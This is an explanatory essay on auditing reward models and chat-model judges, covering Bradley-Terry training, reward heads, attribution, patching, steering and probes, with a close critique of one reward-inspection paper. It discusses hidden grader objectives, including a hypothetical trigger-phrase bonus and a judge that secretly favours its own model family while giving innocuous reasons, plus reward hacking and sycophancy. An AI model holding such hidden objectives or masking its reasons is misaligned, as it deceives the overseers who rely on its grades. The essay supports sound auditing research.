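# Auditing the Internals of Reward Models and of Chat-Model Judges

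## Reward models, chat-model judges and hidden objectives

Companies that train large language models need to grade far more text than people can read, so they use other language models for much of the grading. They use the grades in reinforcement learning, which trains a model, called the policy, to produce highly graded outputs more often. They also use them in evaluation to rank finished models. Two common kinds of grader are reward models, which return a single number for a prompt and a response, and chat-model judges, which are general assistant models instructed to compare or score responses and which answer in text.

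A fault in the grader spreads to the policy, because the policy learns to produce whatever the grader favours. In *reward-lens*, a paper on a software library for inspecting reward models, Nadaf (2026) calls the reward model the most safety-critical part of the training pipeline for this reason. If a grader favours something its overseers never intended, and ordinary tests miss it, one remaining option is to examine the numbers the network computes before it outputs a grade. A reward model seems easier to inspect this way than a chat-model judge, since its last step is a single linear layer, but it is not obvious how much that helps.

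### One prompt, two answers

Take the prompt "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Everest?" and two answers. The first is "About 70 °C, because the air pressure there is roughly a third of that at sea level." The second is "100 °C, as everywhere."

A reward model takes a prompt and one answer as a single text and returns a number, without giving reasons. It scores a second answer to the same prompt in a separate run, so it never processes the two answers together. For example, it might return 2.1 for the first answer and 0.7 for the second.

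A chat-model judge usually receives everything in a single prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints a well-known example from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation. The prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge and to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, while ignoring the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The model must then write a short explanation and finish with one letter for the first answer, the second or a tie. Here the judge might write that the first answer has the right temperature and explains it, and then give the letter A. The letter is the verdict, and any text about it, before or after, counts as the judge's written reasons.

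The reward model's number comes from a short formula. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector at each token position, layer by layer. Let $h$ be the vector at the last token after the last layer. The reward is

$$r = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $w$ is a fixed list of weights and $b$ a constant. This final layer is the reward head. In one of the models Nadaf examined, which has about 8 billion parameters, $h$ has 4,096 entries. The head therefore makes up roughly one parameter in two million.

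### What the training loss pins down

Reward models learn from pairs. For one prompt $x$, a person (or another model) has marked one response as chosen, $y_c$, and the other as rejected, $y_r$. The usual training recipe, which Lambert derives step by step, starts from the Bradley-Terry model of preference. Each item has a positive strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ gives

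$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}} = \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training then minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the data:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

With scores of 2.1 and 0.7, the model's probability that the first answer is preferred is $\sigma(1.4)$, or about 0.80. The loss on the pair is about 0.22 if people did prefer that answer. If they preferred the other one, the loss is about 1.62, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

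Only the difference $r_c - r_r$ appears. Add 100 to every score and nothing changes. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt: a reward model could score every answer about cookery five points above every answer about law, and this loss would not register it. So a lone score of 2.1 has no meaning that training has fixed. This is why audits compare pairs of responses. In the difference between two rewards the constant $b$ drops out as well, which leaves

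$$r_1 - r_2 = w \cdot (h_1 - h_2).$$

An auditor who wants to know whether length matters takes an answer, pads it without adding content, and looks at this difference.

### The same trunk with a different end

Reward models and chat-model judges are often the same kind of network up to the last layer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which released a large set of human preference judgements, built its reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an assistant model, by adding one layer that turns the vector at the end-of-response token into a score. The team also built an evaluator that writes a critique before judging. This failed with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so they used a related reasoning model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1, instead.

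A chat model keeps its original last layer, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying that matrix by $h$ gives every possible next token a score, and the scores become probabilities. It follows that a judge's verdict also has a linear last step. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the rows for the letters A and B, then

$$\log \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = (u_A - u_B)\cdot h.$$

The reward model's advantage at the output is thus smaller than the contrast between linear and nonlinear suggests. A judge's direction depends on the verdict format, so asking for a score from 1 to 5 uses different rows of the unembedding matrix. The value of $h$ at the verdict position also depends on everything the judge has already written, which can differ between runs.

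Reasoning reward models fall between the two designs. They are trained to grade, and they write out their reasoning before giving a score or a preference. The literature's terms don't follow this division. *RRC* (2026), a paper on building reward signals, splits the field into "discriminative" models, which return a scalar, and "generative" ones, which grade by producing text. The second label covers both prompted judges and trained reasoners. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward as a scalar model and RM-R1, JudgeLRM and DeepSeek-GRM as reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. There are also hybrids, such as the model in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), whose chain of thought feeds a reward head that outputs a scalar score.

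All of these are in use. The September 2026 version of Lambert's textbook still reports that most preference tuning uses Bradley-Terry reward models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a chat-model judge to train a model that predicts how a software environment will respond. The judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the training reward combines this rubric score with a rule-based check, giving the rubric score nine times the weight. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a rubric-following judge to mark research reports as satisfying, partly satisfying or failing each requirement.

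*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs furthest from the scalar design, dropping scalar reward models for tasks without a checkable answer. Instead, the policy grades responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its grading and answering together. Its developers report robust scoring from few human annotations. This design leaves no separate reward head to inspect, and a hidden objective in the grader would be in the same weights as the policy. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, outcome reward models (which grade the finished response) and generative reward models. Its developers describe the outcome models as efficient and low in variance, but easier for a policy to exploit through superficial patterns. They found the generative models harder to exploit but noisier.

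### Biases and hidden objectives

A bias is a systematic effect that an irrelevant feature has on the score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how policies exploit flawed rewards, discuss verbosity and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) at length. They also point out that a training signal supplied by a judge has the same blind spots as the judge.

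A hidden objective is a systematic scoring rule or goal that the overseers did not intend and that ordinary tests do not reveal. It could come from an accident in the preference data, tampering with that data, or a goal the model picked up in earlier training, and it need not involve any intention on the model's part. An auditor can test for a known bias, such as length bias, by writing padded and unpadded answers and measuring the gap in their scores, but with a hidden objective the auditor does not know which answers to compare. Confirming a length bias after being told to check for one is therefore a much easier test of an auditing tool than finding a rule that nobody has named.

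Suppose a reward model adds three points to any answer containing the phrase "by the lamplighter's almanac". No benchmark contains the phrase, so the rule doesn't affect the model's benchmark accuracy. But adding the phrase to the wrong answer about Everest raises its score from 0.7 to 3.7, and the model then gives that answer a probability of about 0.83 of being the better one. If a policy produced the phrase by chance during training, reinforcement learning would make it more common.

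Suppose a chat-model judge secretly favours outputs from its own model family. Self-preference is a familiar bias when it is not concealed, and *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), a study of 64 open-weight evaluators, lists it among the biases that earlier work had documented. This judge favours its own family only in close calls, where human graders disagree among themselves, and always cites clarity or accuracy in its written reasons, so someone reading them would find nothing odd. A reward model gives no written reasons that could mislead a reader or be checked.

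### Tools for looking inside

Most of the methods start from the residual stream, the vector that a transformer carries through all its layers at each token position. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (feed-forward) sublayer, which works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the vector, so its final value, before the usual normalisation step, is the sum of the starting vector and every sublayer's output. The sublayers and the individual attention heads are called the model's components.

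A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the vectors $h$ it computes for a given text, while the model stays frozen. Researchers label examples for a property, such as whether an answer is correct, and fit a direction $v$ and a constant $c$ so that $\sigma(v\cdot h + c)$ predicts the label on new examples. The probe can detect only the property they labeled. Mukherjee and Sitaram also fit probes to shuffled labels to measure the accuracy a probe reaches when there is nothing to learn. The reward head has the same linear form, but the trunk was trained along with it.

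Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do without labels. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $d_i$ is a dictionary direction (a feature), $f_i$ is its strength on this input (zero for most features), and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector. To interpret a feature, a researcher reads the texts on which it is strongest. This is useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for. But the reconstruction loses information, as Nadaf acknowledges, and a phrase missing from the SAE's training text may have no feature.

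Component attribution measures how much each component contributes directly to the output. In a reward model, this means multiplying each component's contribution to the residual stream by $w$, which splits the reward into one signed amount per component. In a judge, the rows for the verdict letters replace $w$. The method takes little compute, but it leaves out the effects a component has through later components.

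In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one component's activation from the first run into the second, and records how much the second run's output changes. Copying from the run on the dispreferred response into the run on the preferred one tests whether the component was needed for the high score. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the component is enough to restore that score. Replacing the activation with zeros is a cruder version of the method.

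Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activations during a run, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, and varies the strength $\alpha$. If the reward rises steadily with $\alpha$, the direction can affect the output. A large $\alpha$ may put the network into a state that no real text would produce.

These tools support claims of different strength, and Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three. A property is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the activations. It is *causal* if editing the activations changes the output. Showing this requires patching, steering, or removing a component or direction. A property is *used* if the model relied on it in reaching its grade. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim decodability and causality for the judges they study, but leave use open.

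For the lamplighter phrase, the first claim is almost useless. Any competent language model probably represents which words a text contains, so a probe for the phrase would likely succeed on a reward model with no hidden objective. Steering along the phrase direction could raise the reward even if the model never uses that direction when grading real answers. An auditor ultimately wants the third claim, which is the hardest to establish.

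### The case for the reward head, and the doubt

Nadaf gives three reasons for optimism. A reward model's output is a single number, whereas a chat model outputs a distribution over some 50,000 tokens. The output direction $w$ is fixed by construction, so nobody has to choose it. Preference pairs already contain a better and a worse response to the same prompt, which is the kind of contrast that activation patching needs. The argument can go further. Any hidden objective that changes a reward model's scores must ultimately change $h$ along $w$, because no other change in $h$ affects the output.

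The difficulty lies in the trunk that produces $h$, which is as large and nonlinear as a chat model's and often *is* a chat model's trunk with further training. Nadaf notes that the sum along $w$ is linear, but the computation that feeds it passes through normalisation steps and attention, and contains redundant pathways that can substitute for one another. Knowing that the lamplighter rule must contribute along $w$ is not enough for an auditor to identify it, because a real judgement of accuracy adds to the same number along the same direction.

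The single number is simple to state but gives few clues. Wang and colleagues describe reward models as a lossy compression of what people want, in which a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score. The ready-made pairs seldom isolate one cause, because their two responses usually differ in length, tone and content at once. Worse, the pairs tend to come from the same sort of data on which the model already looked normal. If the phrase appears in none of them, patching between them will not trigger the rule.

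## Splitting a reward into parts: two open reward models

Nadaf tested the optimistic case on two reward models with public weights, both built on Llama models with about 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has the plain design, in which one linear layer returns one score. ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B computes nineteen scores and combines them into one. Each model graded about 695 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark that supplies a chosen and a rejected answer for each prompt. The set included 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. The paper is a single-author preprint from April 2026. Nadaf also wrote the library and presents the experiments mainly as a check that the library works.

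### One term for each component

Let $z$ be the residual stream at the last token after the final layer, before any normalisation, written as a sum over the components:

$$z = c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_{64}.$$

Here $c_0$ is the starting vector for the token, and the other 64 terms come from 32 attention sublayers and 32 MLPs. Suppose for the moment that the reward head reads $z$ directly. Multiplying a sum by $w$ is the same as multiplying each part by $w$ and adding up, so

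$$r = b + \sum_{i=0}^{64} w\cdot c_i .$$

To compare two responses, the auditor subtracts one response's list of terms from the other's. The gap of 1.4 between the two Everest answers might consist of 0.9 from the last MLP, 0.6 from the MLP before it and −0.1 from everything else. The calculation needs one run of the model per response, and Nadaf estimates that it takes about ten seconds per pair.

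Nadaf presents this split as exact. But Llama models don't pass $z$ straight to the head. They first apply a step called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its typical size and rescales each entry by a learned weight:

$$h = \frac{\gamma \odot z}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_j z_j^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries, $\gamma$ is the list of learned weights and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. (A tiny constant inside the square root, which prevents division by zero, makes no difference here.) The reward is then

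$$r = b + \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=0}^{64} (\gamma\odot w)\cdot c_i .$$

This split is still exact for a single run. But $s$ depends on all the components, so a component's term no longer equals the change in reward from removing it.

An example with two-entry vectors shows this. Component $p$ writes $(3,0)$, component $q$ writes $(0,4)$, and $\gamma\odot w$ is $(1,0)$. For simplicity, the example divides by the vector's length instead of $s$, which differs only by a constant factor. The sum $(3,4)$ has length 5, so the reward is 0.6, and the split credits all of it to $p$. Without $q$, the vector is $(3,0)$, its length is 3, and the reward is 1, so $q$ lowers the reward by 0.4 even though the split gives it zero credit.

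Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They compared each attention head's attribution, computed with the divisor frozen at its original value, with the actual change in the output when they subtracted the head's contribution and recomputed the divisor. Over 1,000 text sequences, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect. When they fine-tuned a version of the model with a fixed number in place of the divisor, the error fell to exactly zero. Skywork is much larger, with 8 billion parameters, and uses RMSNorm instead of the closely related LayerNorm, so there is no reason to expect the same 49% there. But the GPT-2 result shows that the error can be too large to dismiss as a technicality.

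The error also usually goes in one direction. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single attention heads and found that the residual vector usually got shorter. This shrinks the normalization divisor, which scales up everything left in the stream. They roughly estimate that this alone makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the output, and note that the same mechanism applies to RMSNorm in Llama models.

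Nadaf acknowledges the normalisation step in an appendix. The library takes $w$ straight from the reward head and projects the raw vectors onto it, leaving out $\gamma$ and $s$, while the model's real score includes both. Nadaf accepts this omission to keep the analysis linear and tractable. Yet according to the same appendix, the library's main correctness check is that the terms add up to the model's own score to floating-point precision. On a Llama model that would require rescaling the terms by $\gamma$ and $s$, and the paper doesn't describe such a step. Within one response, $s$ divides every term by the same number, so leaving it out doesn't affect how the components rank, though leaving out $\gamma$ can.

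### ArmoRM's nineteen objectives

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model designed to be easier to interpret than an ordinary one. Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue that if a person could see that a score was 40% helpfulness and 60% length, the length bias would be obvious and fixable. They froze an existing Llama-3 reward model and fitted a linear layer with 19 outputs on top. Each output predicts one kind of rating, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity, and the ratings come from eight datasets of rated responses.

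Two more steps turn the 19 outputs into one score. Most of the outputs rose with verbosity, so the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity output from each of them:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verb}},$$

choosing each $\lambda_i$ so that $r_i'$ had no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. Then a small gating network reads the vector at the prompt's last token and returns 19 weights $g_i(x)$, none negative, which add up to one. The final score is $R = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i'$. The gate lets safety count heavily for a prompt that invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all for a maths problem.

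Now write $w_i$ for the row of the linear layer behind output $i$. Substituting gives, up to a constant for each prompt,

$$R = \Big[\sum_i g_i(x)\, w_i - \Big(\sum_i g_i(x)\,\lambda_i\Big) w_{\text{verb}}\Big]\cdot h .$$

The vector in square brackets serves as $w$. It changes with the prompt, so ArmoRM has no single reward direction across prompts. But the two responses in a preference pair share a prompt, so they also share a reward direction. An auditor could compute the bracketed vector for each pair and split the reward along it, much as in Skywork.

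Nadaf instead uses the plain average of the 19 rows for every prompt, describing it as an approximation for aggregate analyses. This average leaves out the gate and adds the verbosity row, whereas ArmoRM's correction generally subtracts it. So the ArmoRM projections are along a direction that the model doesn't use for scoring, which matters for most of the comparisons below.

ArmoRM did not lose accuracy by having named outputs. It scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the ordinary reward model that supplied its trunk scored 83.6. The names should help an auditor who suspects a familiar bias such as verbosity. They could mislead an auditor looking for a hidden objective, because each output is named after the ratings it was trained on, and other things can also raise it. If the lamplighter phrase raised the helpfulness output by three points, the answer would appear very helpful in the breakdown.

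### Where the preference appears

Nadaf projects the residual stream after each layer onto $w$ and tracks the gap between the two responses to find the depth at which they separate. The paper defines the crystallisation depth as the first point, as a fraction of the network's depth, where the gap reaches half its final value with the same sign. The average crystallisation depths and average sizes of the final gap were as follows.

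| Category | Skywork depth | Skywork final gap | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 6.4 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 9.4 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 5.2 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, the gap opens at around layer 29 of 32 in every category. Nadaf interprets this as a single preference mechanism that forms near the output. In ArmoRM, the gap opens earlier and much less consistently (standard deviations across pairs are 0.22 to 0.34, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 in Skywork), which Nadaf attributes to the multi-objective design.

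The ArmoRM depths may simply reflect the size of the final gaps. Across the four categories, depth rises from 0.64 to 0.78 as the final gap rises from 0.02 to 0.10. When the final gap is close to zero, a small early fluctuation is enough to cross the halfway mark, so pairs that the measured direction barely separates will tend to "crystallise" early. Four averages are too few to show which explanation is right, but using an average direction makes small and noisy gaps more likely in ArmoRM.

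The Skywork result also needs careful interpretation, because it shows only at which layer the difference appears *along $w$*. Earlier layers may already represent which answer is better in some other direction, which the last layers then convert into a score. In that case, a late gap is better evidence of where the model writes its judgment along $w$ than of where it forms that judgment.

The same late layers contribute the most. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest of the 65 terms for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of the three larger categories. In Skywork, the next most frequent components were also MLPs from the last four layers, each in the top ten for at least 186 pairs. ArmoRM's results were more mixed. For safety, its second most frequent component was an MLP about 40% of the way up the model, in the top ten for 139 pairs. This fits poorly with Nadaf's summary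 that the reward signal in both models is in the last three MLPs.

Nadaf also compared the ten most credited components across categories. In Skywork, any two categories shared at least nine of the ten (calculated from the paper's overlap scores). The list is therefore close to useless for telling a helpfulness pair from a safety pair, let alone for spotting an unusual rule. Even if an auditor had a pair with and without the lamplighter phrase, attribution might well credit the extra three points to the last MLP, which also ranks first for nearly everything else. An MLP in a model of this size computes thousands of things, and identifying the MLP doesn't show which of them mattered.

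### Attribution against patching

The paper's main result is negative. For the first pair in each of three categories, Nadaf patched all 64 sublayers one at a time, copying from the dispreferred response into the run on the preferred one. Nadaf then ranked the sublayers by the size of their attribution and of their patching effect, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. This is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

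In Skywork, the correlations were −0.445 for helpfulness, −0.255 for correctness and −0.067 for safety, with a mean of −0.256. In ArmoRM, they were −0.282 for helpfulness, +0.125 for correctness and +0.075 for safety, with a mean of −0.027. Nadaf describes the correlations in the library's documentation as negative to zero and never positive. That is true of the two means, but ArmoRM's correlations for correctness and safety were positive. In both models, a component's attribution was not a useful guide to its patching effect.

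The attribution and patching rankings differed most on Skywork's helpfulness pair. The last three MLPs ranked highest by attribution, with scores of 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. The largest patching effects were at the start of the network, with 30.31 for the first MLP, 11.53 for the second and 6.09 for the first attention sublayer, while the late MLPs had effects near zero. On the correctness pair, the three largest patching effects, between 13 and 16, came from attention sublayers in the first half of the network.

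Each correlation comes from one pair. The paper gives a p-value of 0.0002 for the strongest, but that value was calculated across the 64 components on that one pair, so it can't be used to predict the result on another pair. The paper probably tested so few pairs because patching is slow. A full set of patches took about 30 minutes, so 695 pairs would occupy one GPU for about two weeks per model. Mukherjee and Sitaram later ran a much larger comparison of this kind.

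### A toy model of the failure

Nadaf explains the result by redundancy. A late MLP can go missing because parallel pathways make up for it, whereas nothing downstream can recover what an early layer provides. A model with three components is enough to show how this produces a mismatch. Component $e$ comes early and writes nothing along $w$. Two later components do write along $w$, and they depend on $e$:

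$$a = 4e, \qquad b = 4e - a, \qquad \text{reward} = a + b .$$

In this toy example, $b$ is a component, not the reward head's constant. We can think of $e$ as detecting that an answer is correct, $a$ as turning that into reward, and $b$ as a backup that supplies whatever $a$ fails to supply. On the preferred response, $e = 1$, so $a = 4$, $b = 0$ and the reward is 4. On the dispreferred response, $e$, $a$, $b$ and the reward are all 0.

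| Component | Attribution | Reward after removing it | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e$ | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| $a$ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| $b$ | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Attribution credits $a$ with the whole reward, but removing $a$ changes nothing, because $b$ becomes $4 - 0 = 4$ and replaces the lost reward. Removing $e$ eliminates the whole reward, although attribution gives $e$ no credit. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.5, even though the system is working correctly and both measurements are accurate.

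If the auditor patches in the other direction, copying $a = 4$ into the dispreferred run, where $e = 0$, then $b$ becomes $0 - 4 = -4$ and the reward stays at zero. So $a$ gets all the credit but is neither necessary nor sufficient for the high score. An auditor who trusted the attribution and deleted $a$ to remove an unwanted rule would find the rule still working.

Language models do contain mechanisms like this. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda found the same for individual attention heads across several model families, though the compensation was incomplete and varied a lot between tokens. They describe a mechanism close to $b$, in which a later component normally cancels part of what an earlier one wrote. If the early component contributes $x$ and the later one $-0.7x$, deleting the early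 one also removes the cancellation, so the output changes by only $0.3x$.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer language model in which six attention heads in the third layer removed about 90% of what one head in the first layer had written. Attribution gave the first-layer head sizeable credit for some predictions, such as choosing "bottom" over "top" at the end of a sentence about a cupboard. When the researchers fed that head unrelated text and left the rest of the prompt alone, its credit for "bottom" hardly changed, so the credit had little to do with the sentence. They recommend running activation patching alongside attribution, as Nadaf does.

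Nadaf also suggests that attribution fails more sharply in reward models than in chat models, because a scalar output leaves more room for redundant pathways. That would be a reason to doubt that the reward head makes inspection easier. However, the paper tests no chat models, so the comparison remains a conjecture.

### How far to trust the patches

Redundancy doesn't adequately explain why the last MLP, which had the highest attribution (5.60), had an effect near zero. In the toy model, $b$ comes after $a$ and can react to its absence. Only the normalisation step and the reward head come after the last MLP. If the patch had replaced the last MLP's output at the token that the head reads, the projection onto $w$ would have changed by exactly the difference between the two outputs' projections. The normalisation could have absorbed some of this change, but no backup pathway could have compensated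 for it.

The most likely explanation is in the paper's appendix. The two responses usually differ in length, so the library copies activations position by position from the start of the text and stops at the end of the shorter one. In the Everest example, the preferred answer is longer, so copying stops before its last token, the only one the reward head reads. Changing the last MLP at earlier positions cannot affect the reward, because no attention layer remains to carry the change to the last token. The measured effect would be exactly zero however much the last MLP mattered. Nadaf doesn't give the lengths of the three pairs, so this is only a suspicion, but it would produce the pattern in the paper even if the model had no redundancy.

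The large effects at the other end of the network are suspicious too. If every component took its values from the dispreferred run, the reward would fall to the dispreferred score, so the total effect would equal the gap between the two responses' scores. That gap averaged 6.4 for helpfulness pairs in Skywork. The paper doesn't give the gap for this particular pair, but an effect of 30.31 from a single MLP is nearly five times the average. A single component's effect can exceed the gap without being an error, if other differences between the responses change the reward in the opposite direction. The units may also differ, since the model's actual score includes the normalisation and the lens figures leave it out.

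A simpler possibility is that the patch scrambled the text. The first MLP works on individual words with very little context, and copying by position pairs up unrelated words. In the Everest example, the output for "100" lands on "About", and the output for "°C" lands on "70". Every later layer then receives a mixture of two unrelated words at each position. A drop in reward then shows that the reward depends on the model receiving the right words, but not that the first MLP holds the preference for the better answer. Rushing and Nanda caution that such interventions can create internal states that no real input would produce, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn of many subtleties in applying the technique and interpreting its results. Nadaf's library includes a tool that flags patched activations far from the normal range, but the paper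 reports no results from it.

It is still plausible that attribution fails to predict causal effects, given the toy model and the evidence from language models, but these six correlations add little support. A better test would use pairs of equal-length responses that differ in a few words, so that positions match and the patch reaches the final token. It would also report each effect as a fraction of that pair's gap, which the library can already do.

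### Concept directions and the reward

To find a direction $v$ for a concept, the library takes pairs of texts that differ in that concept, such as confident and less confident answers, averages the difference in their activations, and scales the result to length one. Nadaf did this for six concepts, measured the cosine between each $v$ and $w$ (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular), and then steered along $v$ at six strengths $\alpha$ between −2 and 2. In Skywork, the reward rose almost perfectly linearly with $\alpha$, which looks like a success for the linear reward head. Nadaf calls the slope for each concept causal.

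The ratios in this table are arithmetic from Nadaf's cosines and slopes.

| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | Slope ÷ cosine | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.046 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.062 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.099 |
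| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.085 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.102 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.079 |

In Skywork the ratio is about 2.9 for every concept. The appendix explains why. By default the library extracts the direction at the final layer and adds it back at the final layer, at the last token, and Nadaf mentions no other setting for this experiment. Only the normalisation and the reward head come after that point. Ignoring the normalisation, the change in reward is

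$$\Delta r = w\cdot(\alpha v) = \alpha\,\lVert w\rVert \cos(v,w),$$

so the slope is the cosine multiplied by the length of $w$, for any direction whatsoever. The normalisation divides this by a nearly constant number as long as $\alpha v$ is short compared with the residual vector. A random direction would have given a straight line too. The slope therefore repeats the cosine in different units and isn't independent evidence that the model uses the concept. Had the library added the directions halfway up the network, the later layers would have had a chance to respond, and the result could have been informative.

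Since $v$ is an average difference of final-layer activations, $w\cdot v$ is the average difference in *score* between the two sets of example texts, divided by a length (again leaving the normalisation aside). A positive cosine therefore means that the model scored the "agreement" examples higher on average than their counterparts, which an auditor could learn by running the model and reading the scores, without computing the cosine.

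This also explains why confidence and hedging, which are near opposites, both have positive cosines of similar size in the Skywork column. Perhaps in both sets the examples of the concept were better answers than the ones without it, so that all six directions share a large component related to general quality. Nadaf's four category directions, computed in the same way from preferred and dispreferred answers, also overlap heavily, with cosines between 0.53 and 0.92 in Skywork. Nadaf proposes a future experiment that would remove an exploitable concept, such as agreement, by subtracting its direction from $w$. If the directions do share a quality component, the subtraction would also remove some of the model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

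The ArmoRM ratios vary by a factor of about two, from 0.046 to 0.102. This spread would be expected if the model's score follows a direction that depends on the prompt, since the cosines use an average of 19 rows. Rounding in low-precision arithmetic could also add some scatter. For ArmoRM, steering adds information beyond the cosines, because it suggests that the average direction is a poor approximation of the one the score follows.

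### Bias tests on a handful of pairs

The library also has tests for known biases that need no access to the internals. Each test compares a model's scores for pairs of answers that differ only in length, confidence, formatting, sycophancy or repetition. Nadaf reports the results as Cohen's $d$, the average score difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Skywork penalized length (−1.13), confidence (−2.08), formatting (−0.95) and sycophancy (−5.82). ArmoRM was neutral on length, penalized sycophancy even more strongly (−11.92), and rewarded confidence (+2.40) and formatting (+0.91).

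These figures come from three pairs for length, two for each of the next three biases and one for repetition. With two pairs, a huge $d$ means mainly that the two differences happened to be similar in size. The single repetition pair has no spread, so its $d$ is infinite. Nadaf calls the default tests diagnostic, not statistical, and recommends at least 30 pairs per bias. The results also conflict with a more systematic study, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist.

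Nadaf nevertheless combines the sycophancy test with the positive cosine for agreement, and concludes that Skywork rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. This may be true, but verbosity and confidence also have positive cosines and negative test results. A shared quality component would explain all three cases even if the model did not distinguish substantive agreement from flattery.

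The bias tests and the concept directions require someone to name a concept first, so neither would find the lamplighter rule. The split along $w$ doesn't have this requirement, but it only identifies sublayers, which are too coarse to describe a rule. Nadaf's library can also project the features of a sparse autoencoder onto $w$, but the paper lists this experiment as future work.

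## Probes and sparse autoencoders inside reward models

A direction in a reward model's activations can be much more specific than a sublayer. For example, one direction may track flattery and another may track a single phrase. An auditor can look for such directions with linear probes or sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### A probe for sycophancy

People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward agreement. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe to recognise sycophancy in a reward model's activations and then used the probe as a penalty.

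They labelled 398 examples from four sources. One was survey questions about language technology, in which the user states an opinion and the sycophantic answer agrees with it. A probe trained only on these learned to flag any agreement, so it would penalise a model for agreeing that the Earth is round. They therefore added film reviews, where the user says whether a review is positive or negative, and labelled an answer sycophantic only if it repeated the user's mistake. The other two sources were open questions, such as whether to agree that 2 + 2 = 5 if it makes someone happy, and comments on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike.

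A fifth of the examples served as a test set. Probes on layers 12 to 25 each classified more than 90% of the test examples correctly, and the two researchers chose layer 16, where accuracy was 94%. With only about 80 test examples, the margin of error is around five points. The probe also gave higher scores to sycophantic answers on political questions, a topic absent from its training data.

If $S$ is the probe's score for a response and $R$ the original reward, the new reward is

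$$\hat R = R - \lambda S.$$

Papadatos and Freedman set $\lambda$ so that, among 32 responses to the same poem, the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the original reward. They then had OpenChat-3.5, an open chat model, write up to 32 comments on a poem and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-N sampling). GPT-4 judged how often the comment became more positive when the user said "I really like the poem", and how often it did so when the user disliked it. The positivity gap is the difference between these two rates, and it is near zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion. Starling-LM, a chat model they measured separately, had rates of 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 points.

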